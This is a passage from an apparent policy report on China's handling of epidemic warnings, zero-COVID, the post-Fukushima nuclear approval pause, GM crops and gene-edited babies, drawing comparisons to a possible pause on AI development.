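Huang mostly blames local officials, who kept information from Beijing, and points out that in February 2020 the Party removed its secretaries in Wuhan and Hubei but no national health leader. The removals are weak evidence, because the central leaders chose whom to punish. According to Oxford University Press's chronology, a National Health Commission official told the Wuhan Institute of Virology on January 1 not to release its findings. On January 14 the commission warned provincial health officials about the virus in a confidential teleconference, and followed this with 63 pages of secret instructions.

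Xi gave instructions on the outbreak at a Standing Committee meeting on January 7, but they remain unpublished. Huang infers from leaks and what the government did next that Xi wanted to contain the outbreak without spoiling the New Year holiday. *Wuhan*, Cheng's (2026) review of Dali Yang's book, highlights the phrase "organizational climate of silence". In such a climate, officials can suppress a warning without an order from above.

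### Zhong Nanshan's statement

In mid-January, Yuen Kwok-yung, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, sent China CDC evidence from a family treated in Shenzhen. One of the infected relatives had not been to Wuhan. The National Health Commission then sent a third group of experts to Wuhan, led by the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan. On January 19, hospital doctors answered the group's questions from a script. Zhong kept asking and learned that one patient at Wuhan Union Hospital had infected 14 health workers.

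The group flew to Beijing that evening and met Ma Xiaowei at midnight. The next morning they briefed Vice Premier Sun Chunlan. Zhong and a colleague, Li Lanjuan, then briefed a cabinet meeting, which approved the strictest class of disease controls. That evening Zhong said on television that the virus spread between people. Many doctors in Wuhan had known this for at least ten days, but now the public could protect itself and local officials no longer had a reason to deny it. The National Health Commission began publishing daily figures on January 21, and on January 22 Xi approved the closure of Wuhan and the rest of Hubei.

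About five million people had left Wuhan by the time the city locked down at 10 a.m. on January 23. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had symptoms by January 12, when the city was reporting 41 confirmed cases. The system still responded faster than in 2003. Eighty days passed between the secret report on SARS and the Standing Committee meeting of April 17, compared with 24 days between the first hospital reports in Wuhan and Zhong's broadcast.

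The state then sent more than 44,000 health workers to Hubei, turned 16 exhibition halls and gymnasiums into hospitals, and had police and neighbourhood committees keep people at home across much of the country. On March 19 Wuhan reported no new cases for the first time.

### Expert advice under zero-COVID

For almost three years China tried to eliminate every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. The Party treated the results as proof that its political system was superior, according to ABC 17 News' *China insists its zero-Covid strategy is correct. Challenging it can be dangerous*, so experts who questioned the policy seemed to be questioning the system.

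On July 29, 2021, Zhang Wenhong, a well-known Shanghai epidemiologist, wrote on social media that the virus would keep spreading even if everyone were vaccinated and that every country had to find a way to coexist with it, the South China Morning Post reported. Gao Qiang, a former health minister, attacked the idea of coexistence in a *People's Daily* commentary. Zhang also faced an investigation into claims of plagiarism, and police detained a man for an online comment about coexisting with the virus, Sixth Tone reported. The East Asian Institute's *Coexist with COVID 19 narratives in China* (2021) notes that Gao's side could point out that China had largely contained its epidemic within months in 2020.

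That argument weakened as the virus became more contagious. In November 2021 the Hong Kong virologist Guan Yi warned on television that the policy could lead to economic collapse, according to Fortune's *Top Chinese virologist slams China's 'COVID Zero' policy* (2021). The Omicron variant then reached Shanghai, which had relied on tracing contacts and closing small areas. *The Shanghai Lockdown and the Politics of Zero-Covid in China* (Yang, 2023) describes how Wu Fan, a former head of the city's disease control centre, argued publicly that Shanghai was too important to the economy to lock down. Wu repeated this on March 26, 2022. The next evening the city announced a four-day lockdown for each half of Shanghai, but the lockdown lasted two months. A source close to the city's health policymaking told Yang that Wu had to make an internal self-criticism.

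National experts had medical grounds for disagreeing with Wu. Hong Kong, where many old people were unvaccinated, had just reported the highest COVID-19 death rate in the world. Liang Wannian, who led the National Health Commission's expert group, said Omicron killed more than 10 percent of infected people aged 80 or over. Together, the two groups' arguments supported vaccinating the elderly quickly and then reopening in stages. In May 2022 Cai and colleagues published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths in six months from an uncontrolled Omicron wave, along with advice on how China could reopen safely.

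That same month Xi told the Standing Committee to "struggle against all speech and actions" that questioned the policy. In July the Politburo said that officials must measure the policy's costs in political terms. Pei (2023) argues in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* that after such signals a local official could not even stock up on fever medicine or add hospital beds without appearing disloyal. The leaders mainly wanted a smooth Party congress in October, where Xi was to receive a third term. Freedom House reported that censors also silenced medical professionals who criticised the lockdowns.

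The leaders relaxed some rules on November 10, after the congress. Later that month, a fire in Xinjiang set off anti-lockdown protests that reached many provincial capitals. Pei thinks Xi decided to end zero-COVID at an unannounced meeting on November 27, though no official source confirms it. In Pei's view, the main reasons were the failure to contain Omicron and the damage to the economy, while the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. The government lifted most restrictions on December 7. Zheng writes in *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* that the government had given no timetable and that the change surprised even frontline medical workers.

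### How many people died

China CDC's surveillance suggested that about nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and January 19. It confirmed roughly 81,000 deaths from COVID-19 between December 9 and January 30, all of them in hospitals. Researchers without access to national death records have instead estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number they would normally expect. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, reviewed the published studies and found four national estimates, one of which covers only city residents:

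| Data | Population and months | Excess deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches about mourning and funerals | All ages, December–February | 713,000 | – |
| Obituaries from academic institutions | City residents, December–January | 917,000 | 425,000–1.45 million |
| Survey about deaths in the family | All ages, December–January | 1.35 million | – |
| University obituaries and web searches | Aged 30 and over, December–January | 1.87 million | 0.71–4.43 million |

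Even the lowest figure is almost nine times the official hospital count, but all four estimates are rough. The highest comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which counted deaths among current and retired staff of three universities in Beijing and Harbin, then used searches for words such as "crematorium" to extend the increase to other provinces. Its national estimate is therefore extrapolated from 203 deaths. Fung and colleagues rate all four studies at high risk of bias. They have more confidence in two studies of Shanghai death registers, one of which found 20,990 deaths in a district where about 7,650 were expected.

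Li (2025) used official yearbook data in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* and reached a very different result. After adjusting for age and sex, Li found fewer deaths than expected, although more in 2022 and 2023 than in 2021. The yearbook figures come from sample surveys, and Li cautions that the estimate may not be entirely accurate.

Zero-COVID may still have saved lives overall, despite the bad exit. In *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which gives the lowest estimate in the table, Huang, Li and Yin (2023) calculate that about 1.48 million fewer people than expected died during zero-COVID. If they are right, China still had about 767,000 fewer deaths than expected after counting those from the exit wave. The stronger criticism is that many of those who died that winter might have lived if the government had spent 2022 preparing.

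### Threats to authority and political goals

On one reading of these events, the Chinese system hides early warnings but acts forcefully once the centre sees a threat to its authority. The spring of 2003 fits this reading well. The health ministry had known about SARS since January, and a cabinet meeting on April 2 had little effect on lower officials. The system mobilised only after the Standing Committee met on April 17, eight days after Jiang's story appeared.

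The response in January 2020 fits this pattern less neatly. The cabinet acted the morning after Zhong's group returned from Wuhan, before anyone had exposed a cover-up as Jiang had. Public anger peaked over Li Wenliang's death from the virus in early February, two weeks after the lockdown began. Xi did not call the epidemic a threat to "the whole picture" until January 25, and the phrase could refer to the economy or public order as easily as to the Party. A medical finding from experts the government trusted may have been enough to make it act.

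Yanzhong Huang's work supports a less favourable reading, in which political goals distort the response even after the central leadership has taken charge. In 2003, reported SARS cases fell soon after senior leaders demanded fewer cases. Officials had to answer personally for local case numbers, which gave them a new reason to lie. Quotas for workplace deaths can have the same effect. In February 2020, daily COVID-19 death figures followed a simple formula for ten days, and Wuhan later had to raise its death toll by 50 percent.

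The strongest evidence for this reading comes from 2022. China's leaders had the Omicron case numbers, the example of Hong Kong and a published forecast of deaths, but they still put off preparing until after the Party congress. Better reporting would not have solved this problem, and the reforms since COVID-19 deal mainly with the earlier problem of suppressed warnings. They include the Biosecurity Law of 2020 and a 2023 draft of the infectious disease law that, according to Yang and Li, would let county governments issue warnings and protect people who report outbreaks. Dali Yang doubts that technical fixes can be enough, because those made after SARS failed for political reasons. The Anhui study suggests that training doctors would also help.

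A late but forceful response ended SARS in China because the disease could still be contained five months after the first known case. The same approach stopped the first wave of COVID-19 inside China, but the virus had reached Thailand by January 13. Huang cites a model in which acting two weeks earlier would have reduced China's cases by 86 percent. In both epidemics, officials had a centuries-old tool, quarantine, and enough time for it to work.

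If people lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be no second attempt. Officials might have no equivalent of closing a city, and they could not count on having 24 days to decide. They would need to act on a warning before the harm was visible, which they did not do in either epidemic. Even Zhong, who had unusual access to the leaders, persuaded them with evidence that 14 health workers had been infected. Scientists warning about loss of control would have to persuade the leaders without comparable casualties.

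## Nuclear power after the Fukushima accident

In March 2011, five days after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, China's State Council stopped approving new reactors, and it did not resume for 19 months. Among China's past decisions, this is the closest to a pause on AI. The government halted approvals even though nuclear power had not yet caused a serious accident in China and it wanted reactors for growth and cleaner air. It had also made a large Chinese reactor one of 16 priority projects in science and technology.

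### The programme before the accident

At the time of the accident, China had 13 working reactors. Kaiyuan Securities, a Chinese broker, puts their capacity in 2010 at 11.1 gigawatts (a large modern reactor supplies a little over one). They produced only 2 percent of the country's electricity, according to Physics Today's *China suspends approval of new nuclear power plants* (2011). But the state had approved about 34 reactors, and companies were building 26 of them, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, an industry profile. IndustryWeek's *China Orders Inspections of Nuclear Plants* estimated that China had about 40 percent of the nuclear plants under construction worldwide.

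The government was also raising its goals for nuclear capacity. A plan published in 2007 called for 40 gigawatts by 2020. In 2009 officials increased the figure to 70, as M. V. Ramana and Amy King recount in a chapter of *Learning from Fukushima* (Van Ness and Gurtov, 2017). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, intended to update the official plan after the legislature met in March 2011.

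In January 2011, shortly before the accident, the State Council Research Office, which advises the cabinet, criticised the enthusiasm of provinces and companies for new plants. In a report, the office recommended that China have no more than 70 gigawatts in operation by 2020, so that suppliers could maintain quality. It also called for fewer second-generation reactors, the older designs that Chinese companies were building quickly, and more third-generation ones, which it considered about a hundred times safer.

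The office was also worried about the regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which had about 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020. The office did not call for a halt, but it wanted to take the regulator out of the environment ministry and make it an independent body directly under the State Council.

### Nineteen months without approvals

Immediately after the accident, the government said that its nuclear policy would not change, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China responds to Fukushima* (2012). But on March 16 a State Council meeting under Premier Wen Jiabao suspended approvals, including those for projects where preparatory work had begun. It ordered inspections of all nuclear facilities and made any new approvals wait for a national safety plan. Beijing Review's *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants* (2011) reported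 that the meeting's statement also assured the public that every working reactor in China was safe. The Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012) describes China as the only major nuclear country that suspended new approvals.

The suspension delayed four approved reactors that were about to start construction, along with a demonstration reactor of a new gas-cooled type. The 13 working reactors kept running, and companies went on building the other 26 during the inspections. Inspectors finished checking the working plants in three months and the building sites by October 2011.

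Their findings came out only in June 2012. They judged China's nuclear facilities basically safe but still vulnerable to extreme natural disasters, according to Dialogue Earth's *Public fears check Chinese nuclear* (2012). On May 31, the State Council had approved the safety plan, under which China was expected to spend about 80 billion yuan ($13 billion) by 2015 on improving safety at 41 reactors. But it did not pass the development plan that the industry was waiting for. A few months before China was due to change leaders, an expert close to the process told the reporter, Cui Zheng, that construction was unlikely to start soon "for the sake of stability".

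In October 2012 the State Council adopted both plans and approvals resumed. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reported that the council would approve only a "small number" of projects a year, all with third-generation designs. Peimani (2012) explained in *Nuclear energy key to China's development* that new plants could be built only on the coast until the five-year plan ended in 2015. The target for 2020 became 58 gigawatts in operation, which was 12 below the goal set in 2009 but 18 above the 2007 plan, with another 30 gigawatts under construction.

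Officials carried out these decisions but made some allowance for earlier promises. Construction began in late 2012 on Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4, two of the four reactors that had waited, although both were upgraded second-generation designs. Construction on Fuqing 5 did not begin until May 2015, after its owner had switched to the Hualong One, a new Chinese third-generation design.

### Who argued for caution

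Safety regulators had the most direct influence because they helped write the terms on which approvals could resume. The environment ministry issued guidelines for disaster stress tests within two days of the State Council's decision, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). It also compiled the safety plan, in which it complained that China's many reactor types and safety standards were hard to manage. But the regulators wanted the industry to resume safely, and in February 2012 their head, Li Ganjie, was already telling the public to be confident about nuclear power.

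China's nuclear regulator did not gain much power of its own after the accident, and it still belongs to the environment ministry. Zhou Yun, a researcher at Harvard, had pointed out in 2010 that the large state-owned nuclear companies answered to the State Council, which left the regulator with little authority over them. Xu Yi-chong, a political scientist, argues that China's regulatory framework remains captive to entrenched interests. In *The China Syndrome* (2015), King and Ramana conclude that officials adopted various safety measures after 2011 but did not always put safety ahead of energy targets or the interests of local governments and nuclear companies. In 2025 an international review team found significant progress but stressed that the number of regulatory staff had to keep pace with the industry.

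The State Council Research Office could advise the cabinet directly, and the decisions of October 2012 resemble its report in some ways. The leaders adopted its preference for third-generation reactors and set a lower target than it had proposed, but they did not make the regulator independent. The report preceded the accident by only two months, so nobody can tell how much of its advice the leaders would have taken without Fukushima.

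Critics outside the central government concentrated on inland plants. The best-documented campaign opposed a plant that a state-owned company planned to build on the Yangtze at Pengze, in Jiangxi province. Four retired officials living across the river in Wangjiang county, Anhui province, compared public information about the project with national standards. In July 2011 they sent an 11-page petition to the State Council, the environment ministry, and their provincial and county governments. According to ChinaFile's *Ex-Officials Battle Plan to Build Nuclear Plants*, they alleged that the builders had falsified population data and that villagers had received bribes before a public opinion survey.

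One of the four, Fang Guangwen, emailed the physicist He Zuoxiu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had long opposed inland plants. Shanghai Daily's *Tale of 2 towns at odds over nuclear power plant* reported that the physicist answered within an hour and agreed to hand the petition to state leaders. Whether any leader read it is unknown.

The Wangjiang county government sided with the petitioners in August 2011, when it refused to give the project's organisers geographic data. On November 15 it completed a report asking for the project to be cancelled, which it sent to Anhui's energy bureau. It heard nothing for months. Anhui was preparing four nuclear projects of its own, and one of the retired officials suspected that this was the reason. After a link to the report appeared on a microblog and caused widespread concern, the bureau finally said that it had forwarded the report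 to the NDRC, which made no comment.

He Zuoxiu and the county cannot have caused the March 2011 suspension, because the campaign began after it. They may have contributed to the halt to inland reactors in October 2012, but there were also technical reasons for it. Inland reactors take their cooling water from rivers and lakes, and the World Nuclear Association mentions concern about pollution and losing water during droughts.

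### Why the leaders paused

The accident best explains the timing. The Research Office's warning had not stopped the programme, and planners were about to update its targets when the tsunami hit. Fukushima showed China's leaders what could go wrong at plants like those Chinese companies were building on China's coast. Learning from the accident was also politically easy, since they could blame an earthquake in Japan and did not have to admit any mistake.

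Fear of public anger probably prolonged the pause, as the 2012 remark about "stability" and later cancellations suggest. In July 2013 officials in Guangdong cancelled a $6 billion nuclear fuel plant because of local protests, less than two weeks after announcing it, according to The Economic Times' *Protests force China to nix plan for $6 billion nuke plant* (2013). In 2016 officials gave up a nuclear processing plant in Lianyungang, Jiangsu province, for the same reason. The State Council also drafted a rule requiring developers to consult local people and assess the risk to "social stability". Protests over reactors are a problem of public order, so the Party's concern for its authority supported the argument for safety in these cases.

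Delaying reactors was unlikely to cause blackouts, because nuclear power supplied only 2 percent of China's electricity and other sources supplied the rest. Demand for electricity then grew more slowly as the economy moved away from heavy industry, and in 2015 the average nuclear plant supplied power for 437 fewer hours than in 2014. Ramana and King think that without this economic shift, the decisions made after Fukushima might have changed policy only temporarily. Nuclear companies also faced strong domestic competition. Xu (2017), in *China's Contested Nuclear Future*, describes how coal, wind and solar companies, often backed by local governments, competed with them for customers and government support.

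Ramana and King were only partly right to expect nuclear power to grow more slowly. Approvals on the coast have boomed since 2022, but the inland halt has continued. If weak demand had been the main obstacle to inland plants, the recovery should have removed it. Worries about water and public opinion may matter more there, or wind and solar power may have made inland reactors less necessary.

### From 2012 to 2026

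The State Council had ruled out inland plants only until 2015, and for a time it seemed ready to allow them. A 2014 energy plan called for studies of inland sites, and in September 2015 Focus Taiwan reported that 31 sites had passed a preliminary review. The 2016 five-year plan provided for preparatory work. But no construction followed, and the next five-year plan did not mention inland plants.

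*China is building half of the world's new nuclear power* (Bernardi and Huang, 2024) counts 185 inland reactors with a combined capacity of 201 gigawatts as cancelled. It classifies a project as cancelled after four years without progress, so the government could still revive some of these reactors. Pengze is one of the three projects most likely to be revived because its owner had already spent money on the site. The owner has since built a solar farm and a wind farm there, with less than 5 percent of the planned reactors' capacity.

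On July 31, 2026, the State Council approved eight more reactors, all in coastal provinces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026). The halt on inland reactors therefore continues in practice, more than ten years after it was due to end.

Approvals have come much faster on the coast. The State Council approved between four and six reactors a year from 2019 to 2021 and ten in each of the next two years, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves 11 new reactors*. It approved 11 in 2024 and ten in 2025. With the eight of July 2026, this makes 49 since 2022, for a total investment of nearly 1 trillion yuan, as Yicai Global's *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* reported. Construction has been slower than the government hoped:

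| Target set in | Capacity planned | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 40 GW by 2020 | About 50 GW |
| 2009 | 70 GW by 2020 | About 50 GW |
| 2012 | 58 GW by 2020 | About 50 GW |
| 2021 | 70 GW by 2025 | About 62 GW |
| 2026 | 110 GW by 2030 | 68 GW in October 2026 |

In October 2026 China had 64 working reactors and was building another 39 with a capacity of about 45 gigawatts, according to the World Nuclear Association's outlook report. It would have to finish nearly all of those 39 by 2030 to reach 110 gigawatts.

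The official language has changed with the pace of nuclear development. In 2011 and 2012 the policy was "steady development with safety". The Atomic Energy Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to "active, safe and orderly" development. China Daily reported that Dong Baotong, an environment ministry official, said in 2026 that "coordinating development and safety" was a political responsibility. Officials also use this phrase when they talk about AI.

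### What the pause cost

Equipment suppliers suffered first, and Gu Zhongmao of the China Institute of Atomic Energy said in 2012 that they had been the worst hit, after more than a year without business. Chinese companies also tried to cancel contracts with foreign suppliers for plants that were on hold, and some disputes went to international mediation.

Safer reactor designs cost more to build. A Hualong One costs about 31 percent more than the main second-generation design and needs about 50 percent more steel and concrete. In 2026 Zhang Honglin, a planner at the research institute of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, warned that sharp swings in the pace of reactor construction could leave China short of manufacturing capacity, trained staff and regulators.

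The pause probably contributed to China missing its 2020 target, but so did trouble with the coolant pumps in the first third-generation reactors. China still kept its place in the industry. Several other countries had stopped building or running reactors after Fukushima, and foreign nuclear companies were hoping for new Chinese orders. China now has more reactors under construction than any other country. It takes about six years on average to build one, compared with about nine worldwide, according to figures cited by the EIA (2026), the American government's energy statistics agency.

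### Why a pause on AI would cost more

American companies gained little when China delayed its reactors. If China alone paused AI development, American AI companies could extend their lead in a technology with military as well as commercial uses, and Chinese officials considering the 2026 proposals to slow AI had to take this into account. A reactor takes about six years to build and can run for 60, so a 19-month delay makes little difference over its lifetime. Chinese AI companies would fall behind sooner because the best models are replaced within months, and a company that stopped for as long as China's nuclear planners did could return several generations behind.

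China could also replace the missing electricity with coal, wind or solar power, whereas it has no obvious substitute for advanced AI. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 includes AI among the "frontier technology areas" meant to support growth, according to CSIS's *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*. Nuclear companies now even cite AI as a reason to expand. Lu Tiezhong, the chairman of one such company, wants reactors to be the backbone of the power supply for China's computing centres, as Zheng (2026) reported in *Nuclear power eyed as backbone for surging energy needs of smart tech*.

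A pause on AI would also be harder to enforce. The State Council approves every nuclear project, so it can stop new reactors simply by withholding approval. A few state-owned companies build the reactors, on large sites that are impossible to hide. AI developers are more numerous, many are private, and outsiders cannot easily see what they are training.

The State Council limited what China gave up in 2011 by letting existing reactors run and allowing companies to finish most of those they had started. A similar pause on AI would leave current models in use and hold back only more powerful ones until they met a safety standard. Even this limited pause would probably depend on a matching American commitment that China could verify. Wen did not need such a commitment to stop approving reactors.

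## Genetically modified crops and gene-edited babies

China's government has held back two kinds of biotechnology in recent decades. For more than ten years it kept genetically modified (GM) rice and corn off commercial farms, against the advice of most of its scientists, including the researchers who developed the crops. After He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, the government made such experiments a crime, as most of its scientists had asked. Neither technology obviously threatened Party rule. But Xi later declared both seeds and biosecurity to be matters of national security, and this did not always lead to more caution.

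### Approved but not planted

Chinese plant scientists had strong political support at first. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, several prominent researchers persuaded Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s that China must not miss out on biotechnology. In 1992 China became the first country to approve a GM plant, a virus-resistant tobacco, for commercial growing. Farmers began growing GM cotton in 1997, and by 2000 only three countries had more land under GM crops.

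In August 2009 the agriculture ministry issued five-year safety certificates for two kinds of rice and one of corn. The rice carried a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes the plant poisonous to some insects. The corn produced phytase, an enzyme that helps pigs and chickens absorb phosphorus from their feed. As Cong Cao (2018) recounts in *GMO China*, China seemed about to become the first country to modify a major staple food. But companies did not get the further approval they needed to sell the seed. The certificates expired in 2014, and the ministry renewed them in early 2015, but no commercial planting followed. When the book appeared, cotton and papaya were the only GM crops that Chinese farmers grew commercially.

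Opponents included Greenpeace, many consumers and some academics. They feared illnesses that might take years to appear and damage to China's biodiversity. Some also claimed that the United States was using GM crops to harm the Chinese people, and called leading plant scientists "American agents" because they had studied or worked there. The best-known campaigner was Cui Yongyuan, a former presenter on state television, who spent a million yuan of his own money on a film about GM food in America. He put it online on March 1, 2014, and it had millions of views within days. He was also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an official advisory body, and submitted several proposals against GM crops at its annual meeting soon afterwards.

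The scientists answered that China was already importing huge quantities of GM crops. In 2017 it imported more than 95 million tonnes of soybeans, most of them modified, and the scientists argued that it would have needed fewer if the state had supported its own varieties. Cui had a larger audience than the scientists, though less access to ministries.

The leaders never rejected the technology, and the state kept paying for research. In December 2013 Xi told a conference on rural policy that China should be bold in researching GM crops but cautious in spreading them, and should not let foreign companies dominate the market. Cong Cao says the rice and corn certificates lapsed partly because the leadership did not act as public concern grew. Waiting also did little harm at the time, because farmers could go on growing ordinary rice and imports made up the shortage of animal feed.

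### Seeds become a security matter

The ministry began approving GM corn again in 2019. By late 2023 it had judged 14 genetic changes in corn and several in soybeans to be safe, according to UkrAgroConsult's *China moves closer to commercial planting of GMO corn, soybeans*. In July 2021, when the leaders approved a plan to revive the seed industry, Xi said China should treat seed security as a strategic matter of national security. A bioeconomy plan followed in May 2022 and aimed to feed the country largely from domestic production. A review of *GMO China* links this plan to the leaders' growing worry about depending on world markets.

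Fears about imports had no bearing on whether GM food was safe to eat, and the scientists had been defending its safety for years. This change of subject is easy to miss in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Opponents of GM rice had campaigned for food safety (*shipin anquan*), while officials approved GM corn for grain security (*liangshi anquan*). It probably helped that China uses corn and soybeans largely as animal feed, so the new crops were less likely than modified rice to alarm consumers.

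Chinese farmers planted about 10 million mu (670,000 hectares) of GM corn in 2024. Chu and Cao (2025), in *China ramps up GM corn planting*, reported that analysts and seed companies expected 40 to 50 million mu in 2025, which would be up to 3.3 million hectares but only 7 percent of China's corn land. Feed Strategy's *Global food supply disruptions accelerate GMO adoption* gives a different estimate, with the area doubling from 30 million mu to 60 million by 2026. According to the consultancy AgbioInvestor, China's total GM crop area, including cotton, grew 79 percent in 2025, the fastest growth of any major producer (AgriBusiness Global, *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*).

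The state still controls how much seed companies sell and where farmers plant it, and companies have been left with more seed than they can sell. American farmers adopted GM soybeans much faster once they could buy them. The share of soybean land under GM varieties rose from 17 percent in 1997 to about 68 percent in 2001, according to the Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China’s Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?*

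Officials have not been open about the results either. The ministry called its 2023 trials in 20 counties "outstanding". But three people familiar with the rollout told Chu and Cao that yields of early GM corn had fallen by 10 to 20 percent in some places in 2022 and 2023, because the seed suited local conditions poorly or companies had rushed it to market. As of September 2025, nobody had published those results.

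Food security remains the official reason for new crop technology. In June 2026, Nurmamat reported in *China’s new plan to feed 1.4 billion people* that Beijing's latest agriculture plan backed gene editing. That September, the agriculture ministry issued a crop plan through 2030 that calls for "absolute security in staple foods" and "breakthrough varieties". Xinhua's *China unveils crop farming plan to boost grain capacity by 2030* (2026) summarises the plan without mentioning GM crops, perhaps because the subject is still sensitive.

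The scientists therefore waited about ten years after 2009 for new approvals, and about 15 for planting on any significant scale. They succeeded when their old proposal offered an answer to a problem that worried the leaders more than public suspicion did.

### The gene-edited babies

He Jiankui worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to edit their embryos. The team wanted to disable the gene for a protein that lets HIV into immune cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and another later had a third edited baby.

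Scientists immediately condemned the experiment in public, and more than a hundred Chinese researchers signed a statement calling it crazy. Critics said the technology was not ready for use in reproduction and the editing might cause harmful mutations in children who were unlikely to catch HIV anyway, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. Most critics did not want to end all embryo research. When a team in Guangzhou edited discarded embryos in 2015, the leading Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended the work because nobody intended to produce a child.

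China already had a rule against what He Jiankui did. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, trace it to ethical guidelines that two ministries issued in 2003. The guidelines set no specific punishment, so the state had accepted the experts' advice 15 years earlier without making it enforceable.

In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong announced that He Jiankui had forged the ethics review and acted "for the pursuit of personal fame", Sixth Tone reported. The university fired him the same month. On December 30 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan ($430,000). It had to convict him of practising medicine illegally because the Criminal Law did not mention gene-edited embryos. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The punishment was mild by some foreign standards. Similar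 conduct could bring up to ten years in prison in Britain and 20 in France, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*.

Meanwhile, censors removed much of the discussion from Chinese social media. In Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'*, the researcher Joy Zhang argued that the censorship left even Chinese scientists unable to find out about the case. She also argued that problems are harder to spot early when there are so few places for public debate.

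The leaders' own reasoning is not on record. The affair embarrassed China abroad, but three babies posed no obvious danger to the Party or the economy. The state could also agree with its scientists on a ban without giving up anything it wanted, because no Chinese industry earned money from editing embryos for birth, scientists abroad also wanted a ban, and the culprit was one researcher with forged papers.

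### What the state changed

Lawmakers and ministries then produced a series of new rules. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) describes a gradual move from a "proactionary" approach, which favours trying new technologies, to a "precautionary" one. The wording of the Civil Code below comes from *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, and the wording of the new crime comes from BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

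| In force or issued | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | Binding. Research on human genes and embryos must not endanger health, "offend ethics and morals" or harm public interests |
| March 2021 | Criminal Law, Amendment XI | Binding. Implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos is a crime |
| March 2022 | Party and State Council opinions on the ethics of science | Guidance for ministries and institutions |
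| February 2023 | Revised measures on ethical review | Binding on hospitals, universities and research institutes |
| July 2024 | Guidelines on human genome editing | Guidance. No clinical research on heritable editing for now |
| May 2026 | State Council Order 818 | Binding. Only top-grade hospitals may test new biomedical technologies on people |

In July 2019, the leaders also approved a plan for a national science ethics committee to cover medicine, the life sciences and AI.

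The crime entered the Criminal Law 27 months after He Jiankui's announcement, which is quick for such a legal change. Rules for gene therapy, a much larger business, took until 2026 and were weaker on one important point than first proposed. In 2019 the National Health Commission had proposed that researchers obtain government approval before trying any new biomedical technology on patients, and that the commission itself supervise high-risk work such as gene editing. Under the final text, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), a hospital's own academic and ethics committees approve a trial. The hospital then has five working days to register it with the national health department, which can suspend or stop the trial. Researchers need national approval only to move a treatment from trials into ordinary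 medical use.

Order 818 calls for a "proper balance between development and security", and it serves the biotechnology industry as well as patients. It lets companies sell some advanced therapies without registering them as drugs, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026). Zou and colleagues find that the 2024 guidelines also take a more supportive tone toward innovation than earlier policies did.

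### A death in Shanghai

A recent case shows how these rules work when a hospital has something to hide. Caixin's *Fatal Gene-Editing Experiment Tests China’s Clinical Research Oversight* (2026) describes the death of a six-year-old girl in March 2025 after an experimental gene-editing treatment for a rare developmental disorder. Doctors had tried to edit her own cells rather than those of an embryo, so the crime created after the He Jiankui affair did not apply. Retraction Watch's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026) reports that her parents had paid more than that sum towards the therapy's development.

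The hospital had approved the trial under a provision that did not require consent from national regulators. Its ethics board concluded that the death was "definitely related" to the treatment, the American broadcaster KEYT reported. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) recounts that the hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority and that nobody told the public. In February 2026, the lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, published the underlying research in *Nature* without mentioning the girl.

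*Science* and Retraction Watch revealed the death in July 2026, 16 months after it happened. Shanghai's authorities then investigated and found that the ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence and that the researchers had not reported warning signs from tests on monkeys or other primates. In November the two lead researchers were fired and barred from government science projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). As with SARS in 2003, local officials had known for months, and serious penalties came only after foreign media published the story.

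Order 818 would have made some of this illegal. It forbids charging patients for a trial. If a patient has a severe reaction, the hospital must suspend the trial and report to the national health department within five working days. But a hospital committee like the one that failed in Shanghai would still make the first decision.

### Biosecurity after COVID-19

On February 14, 2020, three weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan began, Xi told a Party commission to make biosecurity part of the national security system and to speed up a biosecurity law. Legislators had begun drafting the law in October 2019, and the pandemic gave it urgency and a higher rank. They passed it in October 2020, and it took effect on April 15, 2021, seven years to the day after Xi presented the doctrine of comprehensive national security.

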